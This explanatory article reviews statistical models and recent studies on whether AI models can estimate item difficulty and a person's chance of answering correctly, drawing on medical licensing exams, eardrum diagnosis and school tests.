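# Whether an AI model can estimate how reliable a specific person is on a specific question

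## What it means to estimate one person's chance of being right

Estimating a person's reliability on a specific question means estimating the probability that they answer it correctly. Statisticians in educational testing have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with students and exam questions. It now also comes up whenever an AI model and a trained professional answer the same question differently, because how far to rely on the professional depends partly on how likely the professional was to be right.

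In an emergency department, a physician may diagnose a patient from the few facts recorded at triage, and an AI model may give a different diagnosis. Someone then has to decide how much weight the physician's answer deserves for this patient. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, using 79 real cases from a Boston hospital. Two attending physicians and o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024, each proposed diagnoses from the information available at triage. Two other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from an AI model. o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the two physicians. *Science* published a later version in 2026, for which SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* gives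 67%, 55% and 50%.

Anyone who had to pick a single adviser for all 79 patients would pick o1, but o1 may not be the best choice for a particular patient. At triage, the weaker physician was right about 38 patients and wrong about 41, and we can't tell from that 48.1% rate which group a particular patient belongs to. The physician's chance of being right might be nearer 90% for a complaint they see every week and 10% for a rare infection.

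People can skip this estimate and follow a fixed rule instead. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, clinicians who work with heart scans said that when the software's reading differed from a clinician's, they doubted the software first and treated the patient according to the clinician's reading.

### Difficulty for everyone, for a group and for one person

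An item is a question or case that a person has to answer. Answers can be recorded in a grid with one row per person and one column per item, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The share of zeros in a column is the item's difficulty for the people in the grid. Exam boards can measure this difficulty well. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 667 questions from the United States medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students.

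If we keep only the rows for second-year residents, the same column gives the item's difficulty for that group, which can be a very different number. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), thirteen clinicians in Seoul sorted 100 photographs of eardrums into two diseases or neither. Across all the photographs, professors were right in 78.7% of their readings, senior residents in 65.0% and junior residents in 54.4%. For one photograph, the difficulty for junior residents would be the share of five people who misread it, so it could only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Groups that more closely resemble the person in question tend to have fewer people in them, which makes the estimate coarser.

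Person-specific reliability is the probability that one named person answers one specific item correctly. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, averaging a person's row gives their overall accuracy, like the 48.1% above, and averaging an item's column gives its difficulty. Neither average is the probability for that person on that item. That probability is hard to check because the person has normally answered the item only once, either right or wrong.

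In practice, people estimate an individual's chance of being right from the success rate of a reference class, a group of similar people or cases. If we say that a particular junior resident has a 54% chance of being right about a particular photograph, we are using all five junior residents and all 100 photographs as the reference class. Yi and colleagues don't report each clinician's accuracy, so it is unclear how far off the 54% would be for the best or worst of the five.

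Most of the direct evidence on language models is about estimating how hard questions are for large groups of test-takers. It applies to a specific physician only to the extent that people of similar skill tend to get the same questions wrong.

### Before and after the answer

An estimate made before the person answers can use only the question and what is known about the person. It helps in deciding whom to ask. After the person answers, perhaps with a rationale (a written explanation), the estimator can also judge the answer itself, and who gave it may matter much less. Suppose an AI model has worked out its own answer and is 95% sure of it. If the person gave a different answer and only one can be right, the person has at most a 5% chance of being right, however good their record.

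In the eardrum study, a professor's chance of being right was much lower when the professor disagreed with the AI system, an image classifier that was right on 95 of the 100 photographs. The study's three professors made 300 readings without seeing the system's answers, and 78.7% of these were right. In 76 of the 300, the professor's answer differed from the system's. The published counts imply that the professor was right in only 12 or 13 of those 76, or about 16%.

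The professors' lower accuracy on those images can be explained by the fact that they were images where the professors and the system disagreed. If a professor is right 78.7% of the time, the system is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, then only the professor is right in about 4% of readings (0.787 × 0.05) and only the system is right in about 20% (0.213 × 0.95). The professor should therefore be right in roughly 16% of the disagreements, which matches the observed result. The system was also less accurate on these images. It was right in 61 or 62 of the 76, about 81%, so an estimator that still assumed 95% after seeing the disagreement would have been overconfident.

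How a person responds to the system's answer is further evidence of whether they are right. When professors rejected the system's answer, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases (42.3%). The figure was 14 of 30 (46.7%) for senior residents and 8 of 48 (16.7%) for junior residents. So rejecting the answer seems to be some evidence that a professor is right but little evidence that a junior resident is, though these are small counts from few people. Yi and colleagues also kept only photographs on which two ear specialists had agreed, which probably removed the ears that were hardest to diagnose.

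All of these percentages could pass for "how reliable a professor is". They differ in what the estimator knew at the time.

### The Rasch model

The simplest formula for the probability in one cell is the Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability is a single number for a person's general skill in a domain, which statisticians estimate from many answers. Difficulty is measured on the same scale here, so it is no longer a percentage. The person's chance of being right depends only on the gap between the two numbers, and it is 0.50 when they are equal.

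Suppose a physician's ability exceeds an item's difficulty by 1. The chance of a correct answer is then 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Now suppose an AI model estimated the difficulty by reading the question and was off by 0.5. If its estimate is too high, the gap appears to be 0.5 and the formula gives 0.62. If its estimate is too low, the gap appears to be 1.5 and the formula gives 0.82. An AI model that answers 70% of such items correctly would seem more reliable than the physician in the first case and less reliable in the second.

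The same error matters little at the extremes. With a true gap of 4, a mistake of 0.5 in either direction still gives an estimate of 0.97 or 0.99. The error matters most on questions the person could easily get right or wrong, which are the ones where somebody would want the estimate.

An error in estimated ability has the same effect as an error in estimated difficulty. Ability is often the less certain estimate, because an item usually receives more answers than a person gives. If both estimates are off by 0.5 and the errors add up, the physician's 0.73 becomes 0.50 or 0.88.

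Some test-makers add two numbers per item to this formula: how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and a floor for lucky guesses. Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM, uses this version, and *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) takes its difficulty figures from that exam. With a floor of 0.2 and the same steepness as above, a gap of 1 gives a chance of success of 0.78 instead of 0.73.

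Neither formula has a term for a person's particular strengths and gaps. Jeon, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions*, make the point with a constructed example, in which four people answer three algebra items and three geometry items of equal difficulty:

| | Algebra 1 | Algebra 2 | Algebra 3 | Geometry 1 | Geometry 2 | Geometry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
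| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each person gets three of the six items right, and two of the four people get each item right. The Rasch model therefore estimates the same ability for every person and the same difficulty for every item, so it gives a 0.50 chance of a right answer in all 24 cells. But someone who knew that Person 1 can do algebra but not geometry could predict that person's results almost without error.

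Jeon and colleagues address this by giving every person and every item a position on a map. They start from the Rasch formula, in which the log odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty, and subtract a further amount that grows with the distance between the person and the item. A weight controls how much the distance counts, and setting it to zero gives the Rasch model. Real exams are never as tidy as the table, so how much the extra term helps has to be measured. The positions also have to come from people's answers, and an estimator that has seen only the question does not have them.

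### Good ordering, wrong probabilities

Researchers grade these estimates with measures that are easy to mistake for one another.

Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. If four items run A, B, C, D from easiest to hardest and a model orders them A, C, B, D, rho is 0.8.

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. For example, an estimator might rate the risk of error in four answers, giving 0.9 and 0.4 to the two that turn out wrong and 0.6 and 0.2 to the two that turn out right. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, so the AUROC is 0.75.

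*Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* defines calibration for medicine as a match between predicted and observed risk, so that among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% go on to have the event. Similarly, if a calibrated estimator gives each of ten answers a 70% chance of being correct, about seven should be correct. But an estimator can be calibrated without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Assigning 54.4% to every unaided reading by a junior resident in the eardrum study would give perfect calibration on that set, with an AUROC of 0.5.

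The reverse failure, ranking items correctly but misjudging how hard they are, matters more here. For a physician of ability 1, the Rasch model gives chances of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27 of correctly answering items of difficulty 0, 1 and 2. An AI model that estimates each difficulty two units too low still ranks the items perfectly, with a rho of 1, but the chances become 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73. These add up to about 2.6 expected correct answers, while the physician will average 1.5.

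An error of two units is realistic. Brant and colleagues asked ten language models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM items from 1 to 10, and all ten rated the items too easy on average. OpenAI's o3 was about 3 points too low, or about two units of difficulty, since 1.5 points on their scale correspond to one unit. Adding a constant to o3's ratings reduced its root-mean-square error from about 3.5 points to 1.8 but left its rank correlation unchanged at a poor 0.21. Choosing a method by error alone would favor giving every item the average difficulty, which had the lowest error on the full exam (1.19 points) but a rank correlation of zero, because it doesn't distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

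In medical risk prediction too, models that rank patients about equally well can give the same patient very different probabilities. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) trained five statistical models to predict a blood clot in the leg from the same six facts about each of 6,087 patients. The AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, a difference most readers would consider negligible. For one patient, the five probabilities ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. Poor calibration in two of the models explains part of this spread. But for another patient, the three models with the highest AUROCs gave 0.011, 0.012 and 0.028, two below and one above the researchers' threshold of 0.02 for a suspected clot.

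Ranking a physician's cases by how likely the physician is to be right is enough to choose which ones should get a second look. Comparing the physician's chance of being right with an AI model's requires probabilities, which a good rho or AUROC does not provide.

Researchers disagree about what an AI model would need to see before it could estimate a person's chance of being right. Some think the question is enough, because its text largely determines how hard it is and people with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Others think capable models misjudge how hard a question is for people, since the models can easily answer much of what people get wrong. Li and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.28 between models' difficulty estimates and real difficulty across 21 models and four exams, and only 0.13 on the medical licensing questions. A third group thinks the estimate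 requires the person's record, or at least a description of the person, since two people of equal ability can fail on different questions. A fourth would wait for the person's written reasoning, which may reveal a mistake that no record could have predicted. The most sceptical view is that success on a single question depends on too many unobserved factors for anyone to predict it or check a probability for it.

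## The case for reading difficulty from the question itself

The main reason to think a question's text can help predict how people will do on it is that the same details tend to mislead people with similar training. If a case description includes a symptom that points to the wrong disease, every physician who reads it sees that symptom, and a good enough reader could notice that it is misleading before anyone has answered. The text is also always available, whereas a new patient's case has no record of how well other physicians answered it, and the physician on duty may have no usable track record either.

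Exam boards face the same lack of data with every new item. They usually find out how hard it is by placing it in a live exam among established items and waiting for the results. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, say that reviewing those results can take several months or even a year. Meanwhile, candidates may sit exams of unequal difficulty. Field trials also show items to candidates before the items count, which Dunn et al. (2026) describe as a test security problem. An estimate from the text would avoid these problems. Even a rough estimate could help, since a test maker could combine it with the answers from a small trial.

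### Early results on medical exams

Some early attempts to predict difficulty from the question itself worked well. Wang and colleagues cite a 1981 study of standardized reading tests in which simple features of the passages, questions and answer options accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how many people answered each item correctly.

Difficulty proved much harder to predict for medical exams. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which Ha, Yaneva and colleagues predicted the difficulty of 12,038 items from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). They used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), 113 linguistic features, and measures of how hard each item was for an automatic system that looked up answers in a medical database. Predictions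 using all of these correlated with real difficulty at r = 0.32, which accounts for about 10% of the variation (the square of the correlation). No single feature had a correlation much above 0.11.

In 2024 the National Board of Medical Examiners released 667 retired USMLE items for a public contest, the BEA 2024 shared task. Li and colleagues later found an average rank correlation of only 0.13 on these licensing questions. The 17 teams could train their systems on 466 items of known difficulty and had to predict the difficulty of the other 201. The winning system reached a rho of 0.25. Its root-mean-square error was 0.299, compared with 0.311 for giving every item the average difficulty. That baseline, which ignores the content of the question, ranked 16th among the 43 submissions, so most submissions did worse than it.

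Ha and colleagues had already suggested that surface features fail to predict difficulty because the people who write USMLE items follow rules against padding, red herrings and long or complicated wording. The rules also forbid accidental hints, such as a correct answer that is longer than the others or repeats a word from the question. These rules make the exam fairer, but they remove most of the surface features that a program could use to tell a hard item from an easy one. The text may still contain useful information about difficulty in what the question requires of the reader, which a count of words or clauses would miss.

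### What a good reader could notice

In a companion study, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) tried to identify that information. They gave Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, the 466 USMLE training items with their measured difficulty and asked it to describe what separated the hard ones from the easy ones. They did the same with 370 items from the Physician Assistant National Certifying Examination (PANCE). The resulting descriptions focused on how the clues relate to the right answer and to competing answers, and gave little or no weight to the length of the question, the number of options or the presence of images.

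One easy PANCE item describes a man who has been drowsy in the daytime for six months and has snored loudly for two. The question names obstructive sleep apnea and asks which finding would best support that diagnosis. The answer is a body mass index above 30, and every clue supports it.

A much harder item describes a woman who has been binge drinking and responds to questions only by grimacing. She seems to need a breathing tube, and "endotracheal intubation" is one of the options. But her gag reflex is intact, and the correct answer is to give fluids. To get this right, an examinee has to give the small detail about her gag reflex more weight than her striking lack of response.

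Other items are hard because they depend on a fact that nobody could work out from the case. In one, the examinee must identify which part of a woman's medical history rules out a copper contraceptive device. The answer is Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body, but her history also includes a blood clot, an ectopic pregnancy and chlamydia, which all sound like reasons for caution. In a third group of items, several options are reasonable and the examinee has to pick the best. For example, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin has a dangerously high reading after taking a double dose by mistake, and the right response is only to withhold that evening's dose.

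These accounts are plausible, but a model wrote them after seeing which items were hard, and no medical educators have checked them independently. They also didn't improve predictions when Xiong and colleagues gave them as guidance to 12 models rating new items. All five commercial models then ranked the items slightly worse on both exams. Claude Opus 5's own rho on USMLE fell from 0.443 to 0.436. The guidance may not have helped because the models were already picking up on much of what it described.

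### Turning comparisons into a scale

The judges-and-examinees study measured how much of this information models can extract from a question they have not seen before. It used the same two exams and six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Test makers could run such models themselves on unreleased questions, which they may not be allowed to send to an outside company. As a judge, each model saw the question, the options and the correct answer.

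The six judge models first gave each item an absolute difficulty rating from 0 (the item most examinees get right) to 100 (the item fewest get right). Ratings from the best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, had a rank correlation with real difficulty of 0.349 on the USMLE training items and 0.411 on the PANCE items.

The researchers then asked the same models which of two items more examinees would get wrong. They paired each item with at least 40 others, which for USMLE came to 13,520 of about 222,000 possible pairs. A model's choice can depend on which item comes first, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders. If the model picked a different item each time, each item got half a win.

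To turn wins and losses into a scale, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings. It gives every item a score, and the scores determine how often one item should beat another:

P(A judged harder than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the Rasch formula with a second item in place of the person. Suppose a model judges A harder than B in 3 of 4 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so A's score should be 1.1 higher than B's. If the model also judges B harder than C in 3 of 4 comparisons, B's score should be 1.1 above C's and A's 2.2 above C's. A gap of 2.2 means that the model should judge A harder than C in about 9 of 10 comparisons. Because we can calculate this without comparing A with C, comparing a small share of the possible pairs can be enough.

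Real comparisons are less consistent. Suppose someone does compare A with C four times, and A wins only three. The gaps between A and B, B and C, and A and C can't all be 1.1. The standard fitting method chooses scores that make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A has won 6 of its 8 comparisons, and the best fit puts A about 0.76 above B and B about 0.76 above C. These scores give A 2.7 expected wins in its four comparisons with B and 3.3 in its four with C, for a total of 6. In the study, each item's score came from its results against about 40 opponents, taking into account how hard each opponent seemed to be. An item that won every time would get an infinite score, so the researchers added a small penalty on extreme scores.

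The comparisons predicted difficulty better than the ratings did. Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.424 with real difficulty on USMLE and 0.439 on PANCE. It chose the harder item in about 64% of pairs on each exam, and in more than 80% of the pairs that were furthest apart in difficulty. For most models, 10 to 15 comparisons per item gave about 95% of the correlation that 40 gave.

Xiong and colleagues think comparisons work better because rating a question on an absolute scale requires some idea of how able the examinees are, while comparing questions mostly doesn't. They cite a 2024 study in which Raina and Gales tested a much weaker model, ChatGPT-3.5, on 658 reading questions. The rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.183 for the model's absolute ratings and 0.404 for its comparisons.

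However, a Bradley-Terry scale is only as accurate as its judge. Gemma 3 27B, an older Google model, made the same choice in both orders for 82% of PANCE pairs, but only 54% of those choices were correct, and its scores correlated at just 0.06 with real difficulty. The scale also has no fixed zero or unit, so a test maker needs some items of known difficulty to convert the scores into the probability that an examinee answers correctly.

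### Models as examinees

The same study also had 13 open-weight models answer the items as simulated examinees, this time without seeing the correct answers. If a model is uncertain about an item, people may be uncertain about it too.

The researchers took four signals from the probabilities that a model assigned to the options. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, and C and D 0.1 each. The first signal is whether the model's top choice is correct, which it is here. The second is the probability of the correct option, 0.5. The third is the margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities, which is 0.2. The fourth is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Here it is 1.17, on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 1.39 (an even split among four options).

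Whether the model got the item right was the least informative of the four measures, with a correlation of at most 0.27 on either exam. The model's probabilities were more informative. The probability of the correct option reached a correlation of 0.327 on USMLE, using Mistral Small 3.1, and 0.386 on PANCE, using Llama 3.1 70B. Neither model is especially strong, which makes sense because a model that is nearly always right and sure responds to hard and easy items in the same way. Li and colleagues found that telling a strong model to act like a weak student does not reliably solve this problem.

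Finally, Xiong and colleagues combined the best signals with a few surface features, such as the length of the question. They fitted the combination on the training items and tested it on 201 USMLE and 158 PANCE items that had played no part in the fitting:

| What the prediction used | USMLE (rho) | PANCE (rho) |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features only | 0.228 | 0.100 |
| Surface features and simulated answers | 0.379 | 0.403 |
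| Surface features and comparisons | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| Surface features, comparisons and simulated answers | 0.447 | 0.480 |
| All of these and absolute ratings | 0.436 | 0.494 |
| One absolute rating by Claude Opus 5 | 0.443 | 0.488 |

Most of the improvement comes from the comparisons. Adding the simulated answers raised rho by 0.022 on USMLE and 0.030 on PANCE, and both gains are small enough to be due to chance. The test sets are also small, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.329 to 0.551 around 0.447 and from 0.366 to 0.607 around 0.494.

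The last row of the table is probably the best evidence for the optimistic view. Claude Opus 5 read each item once and gave a single number, without seeing any of the exam's difficulty data. It did about as well as a system that used thousands of comparisons, several simulated examinees and hundreds of items of known difficulty. It also did far better than the 2024 contest winner on the same 201 items. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested the same way in the companion study, reached 0.394 on USMLE and 0.421 on PANCE.

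Memorization could explain part of the USMLE result, because those items have been public since 2024. It is less likely to explain the PANCE result, where the difficulty figures were never public and the correlations are slightly higher.

### Stronger results on school tests

A question's text predicts its difficulty considerably better for young children. Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*, used arithmetic tasks from a Dutch online learning system in which the average task had been answered hundreds or thousands of times. They sampled 60 tasks in each of six areas, from addition to word problems, and had GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen judge their difficulty. The prompt gave the school grade and time limit but not the correct answer.

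The average rank correlation was 0.486 when the models estimated the share of children who would solve a task, and 0.730 when they compared every possible pair of tasks within an area. With pairwise comparisons, the correlation was highest for subtraction (0.845) and addition (0.835) and lowest for word problems (0.617).

The absolute estimates were weak partly because the models could answer only to one decimal place, so many tasks tied. Kolesnikova and colleagues therefore also looked at the probabilities a model gave to the other possible numbers. These can separate two tasks that both get 0.8 if the model came closer to answering 0.7 for one of them. Using these probabilities and adding two example tasks of known difficulty raised the average from 0.486 to 0.672, without any comparisons.

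These figures seem respectable compared with those of human experts. In the research that Kolesnikova and colleagues review, the correlation between experts' estimates and real difficulty ranges from about zero to 0.9. Averaging several experts' estimates usually helps, and pooled estimates have reached correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, but one study found correlations below 0.50 even after extensive training. In another study, on university exams in neural networks and machine learning, language models' estimates had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.35 with real difficulty, but were still better than the professors' estimates.

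*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues), however, found that open models were poor at directly judging how hard school mathematics problems are for real students. Simulating whole classrooms gave more promising results.

*Estimating Item Difficulty Using Large Language Models and Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms* (Razavi and Powers, 2025) reports the highest correlations. The study used 5,170 mathematics and reading items for American children from kindergarten to fifth grade. A language model's direct ratings correlated with real difficulty at 0.81 to 0.83. In a second method, the model rated each item on features that experts had helped to draw up, 20 for mathematics and 13 for reading. A tree-based algorithm then predicted difficulty from those ratings by combining the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts items by a series of yes-or-no splits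 on the features. This raised the correlation to 0.87.

But these correlations pool all the grades. Fifth-grade items are generally harder than kindergarten items, so a method that could identify only an item's intended grade would still do well. Within single grades, the tree-based predictions had correlations of 0.37 to 0.70 for mathematics and 0.62 to 0.82 for reading. These within-grade figures are the relevant ones for predicting which of two questions a particular group will find harder.

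Test makers who already have many items of known difficulty can also train a small language model to predict the difficulty of new ones. Wang and colleagues did this with 1,443 reading and writing items from a college admission test, each labeled easy, medium or hard. They trained ConvBERT, a small model from 2020, on 1,010 of the items, tuned it on another 216, and tested it on the remaining 217. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.632 with the labels, compared with 0.600 for GPT-4.1 without any training on the items. They also report quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalizes confusing easy with hard four times as much as missing by one level. ConvBERT scored 0.625 on this measure and GPT-4.1 scored 0.578.

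The GPT-4.1 figure is the best result from the many settings Wang and colleagues tried. With the same prompt but a different temperature, which controls how random the output is, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.447. ConvBERT's lead may therefore be larger in practice than the gap between the two models' best figures, though it is hard to be sure with 217 test items.

Training small models helped much less on the USMLE contest items. In *Item Difficulty Modeling Using Fine-Tuned Small and Large Language Models*, Li, Jiao and colleagues got a lower error than the contest winner, but Wang and colleagues give the paper's best error as 0.2926, only about 2% below the winner's.

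Correlations are probably lower for medical exams than for school exams because the source of difficulty is less visible in the question. Adding 47 and 86 is harder than adding 7 and 8 for almost any seven-year-old, and the reason is visible in the digits. The difficulty of the Wilson disease item, by contrast, depends on how many candidates happen to have learned one fact about copper. Questions put to professionals look more like the Wilson disease item, so the medical correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 are a better guide to them than the 0.7 or 0.8 from primary schools.

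### The length of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The length of the trace might be another sign of difficulty, and collecting it would take no extra work, since the model produces the trace anyway.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared trace length with the time people took on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The rank correlation across puzzles was between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models, and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering.

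Puzzles that take people longer tend to get longer traces, but the relationship is weak. Time also doesn't measure error, since a person can take a long time and be right, or give up quickly and be wrong. In the same study, the relationship between an attempt's length and its success ran in opposite directions for people and for the reasoning models. Trace length is therefore weak evidence of how long people will need and, on these results, no direct evidence of how often they will fail.

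### What a correlation near 0.45 leaves open

A rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for roughly 20% of the variation in difficulty between items. If predicted and real difficulty both follow a bell curve, the prediction also puts two randomly chosen items in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About four in ten of the items it places in the hardest fifth belong there. The prediction would be useful for choosing which cases get a second opinion, though it would miss more than half of the hardest ones.

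The probabilities are less accurate than the ordering. PANCE difficulties are on the Rasch scale, so we can calculate how the errors would affect an individual estimate. The combined predictions on that exam had a typical error of about 1.0, compared with 1.16 for surface features alone. An error of 1.0 would change the 0.73 for the physician in the earlier Rasch example to 0.50 or 0.88.

This is little information by the standards of a field trial, as a rough calculation shows. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its squared error, so reducing the error from 1.16 to 1.0 raises the precision from about 0.74 to 1.0, a gain of roughly 0.25. In the Rasch model, a single answer from an examinee whose ability matches the item also adds 0.25. On PANCE, then, reading the question with the best available method gave about as much information as watching one well-chosen person try it. An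 exam board can easily find more people, but a hospital usually can't try out a question about a newly arrived patient on several people first, so even this much information might be worth having there.

The hospital would also lack the correct answer, which the models that rated or compared items in both medical studies could see. Knowing the answer makes it easier to spot what might mislead someone, but nobody knows it when a physician and an AI model disagree about a new patient. Of the signals in the judges-and-examinees study, only the simulated examinee's margin and entropy are available without the answer. Their correlations with real difficulty were 0.327 and 0.287 on USMLE and 0.384 for both on PANCE, so much of the information remains, but probably not all of it. However, real patients' notes don't follow item-writing rules, and they may contain surface cues that exam questions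 lack.

All the difficulty correlations above are also for groups. The models predicted the share of medical students who miss an item, or the difficulty of an arithmetic task for Dutch children in one grade. The prompts in the medical studies included little about the examinees beyond which exam they were taking. Even a perfect prediction would give only a typical candidate's chance of success. A liver specialist who sees Wilson disease every month would probably answer the copper question at once, however many candidates missed it, but the text of the question is the same for all of them.

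## The case that capable models misjudge what people find hard

Being very good at solving a problem can make it harder to tell who will struggle with it. A specialist who has known for twenty years that Wilson disease rules out a copper contraceptive may no longer notice how obscure that fact is. This is usually called the curse of knowledge, and Li and colleagues argue that it applies to language models too. If they are right, the rank correlations of about 0.45 on medical exams may not rise much as models get better at medicine, and could fall.

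### Rating questions and answering them

Li and colleagues released their study in December 2025 and published it in July 2026. It covers 21 models, from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to GPT-5. Besides the 667 medical licensing questions, they used reading questions from Cambridge English exams and two sets of questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. The medical and Cambridge questions have difficulty figures on a continuous scale, while the SAT questions are labeled only easy, medium or hard.

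Li and colleagues tested each model in two roles. As an observer, the model saw a question with its correct answer and rated how hard the question would be. As a test-taker, it answered the question without seeing the correct answer. The researchers could then check whether the models' ratings, or their mistakes, ranked the questions in the same order as people's mistakes did.

These are the rank correlations between the observers' ratings and real difficulty:

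| Question set | Questions | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE (medical licensing) | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| All four | 4,183 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The averages are low, and more capable models did not always do better. GPT-5 had a lower overall figure than the older GPT-4.1, and it did worse on SAT mathematics than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which reached 0.40.

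Li and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not reliably improve their estimates. Their figures seem to me to support something narrower, though.

The larger model had the higher average correlation in all five of the study's same-family pairs, such as Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. On the medical questions, GPT-5 had the highest correlation of all 21 models. The overall average of 0.28 includes several small models that could barely do the task, such as Llama 2 7B at 0.04. The evidence that more capable models do worse comes mainly from the strongest models on the school and language exams.

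The ratings also fell within a narrow range that was too low. Advanced models rated most questions as fairly easy, which Li and colleagues interpret as overestimating what students can do. The narrow range can lower the rank correlation, because small random differences can then put two questions in the wrong order.

The models' ratings also agreed more with each other than with the human data. This limits the benefit of averaging several models' ratings, since averaging cancels only the errors that differ between models. Li and colleagues tried averaging, starting with the best model for each exam and adding the others in order of performance. On SAT mathematics, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.66 with 14 models and then fell. On the medical questions, adding weaker models made the result worse almost from the start.

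### Questions that nearly every model gets right

To explain the poor ratings, Li and colleagues made a grid of the models' own right and wrong answers, with models in place of people. They then used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the models.

The models gave very few wrong answers on the medical exam. For 75.6% of the questions, over 90% of the models (at least 19 of the 21) answered correctly. That share was 70.4% for the third of questions that people found hardest, which implies about 78% for the rest. Questions that many medical students got wrong were therefore nearly as likely as the others to be easy for the models.

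On the other three exams, over 90% of the models solved between 22% and 32% of the questions that people found hardest. The opposite was rare. At most 1.3% of the questions that people found easy were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models.

The rank correlation between difficulty for the models and difficulty for people was 0.13 on the medical exam, 0.39 on SAT mathematics and about 0.3 on the other two. The models' answers were about as good a guide to human difficulty as the average model's ratings, but worse than the ratings of a good rater such as GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues describe the answers as an even worse guide than the ratings, which is true only in comparison with the better raters.

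So the curse of knowledge is a good explanation for why a strong model's answers are little help in predicting what people find hard, but a weaker one for its difficulty ratings. GPT-5 answered 94.6% of the medical questions correctly and still ranked their difficulty better than any of the models that made more mistakes, so its high accuracy did not prevent its ratings from reflecting some of what makes a question hard.

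Li and colleagues also checked whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions they got wrong themselves. The average AUROC was 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5, and GPT-5 had the highest average at 0.67. They describe this as a lack of introspection, but the test did not measure that directly, because the models rated difficulty for students, with the correct answer in front of them, and were not asked how likely they were to fail themselves. A model that understood students perfectly would still score about 0.5 if its own mistakes were unrelated to theirs. GPT-5 also made only about 36 mistakes on the medical exam, too few for a precise AUROC. The result is still a good reason not to treat a model's difficulty rating as a measure of its own risk of error.

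### Telling a model to act as a weak student

If models misjudge difficulty because they know too much, one remedy is to tell them to answer like someone who knows less. Li and colleagues had each model answer the questions as a weak, an average and a strong student. They told the models little about what such a student would know, partly to test whether the models could work that out.

Asking a model to play a student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 94.6% of the medical questions right with no role, 93.9% as a weak student and 94.6% as a strong one. Twelve of the 21 models did better on the medical exam as a weak student than with no role. For comparison, under the Rasch model, someone with a 0.95 chance of answering an item correctly would have a 0.87 chance if they were one unit less able and a 0.72 chance if two units less able.

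*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing with 42 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5. The two studies share some researchers and the 793 Cambridge questions, so this is not fully independent evidence. Only 8 of the 42 models did worst when playing a low-proficiency test-taker, better as a medium one and best as a high one. If the instructions had no effect, about one in six models, or 7 of the 42, would produce that order by chance. The average gap between the high and low roles was 0.56 percentage points.

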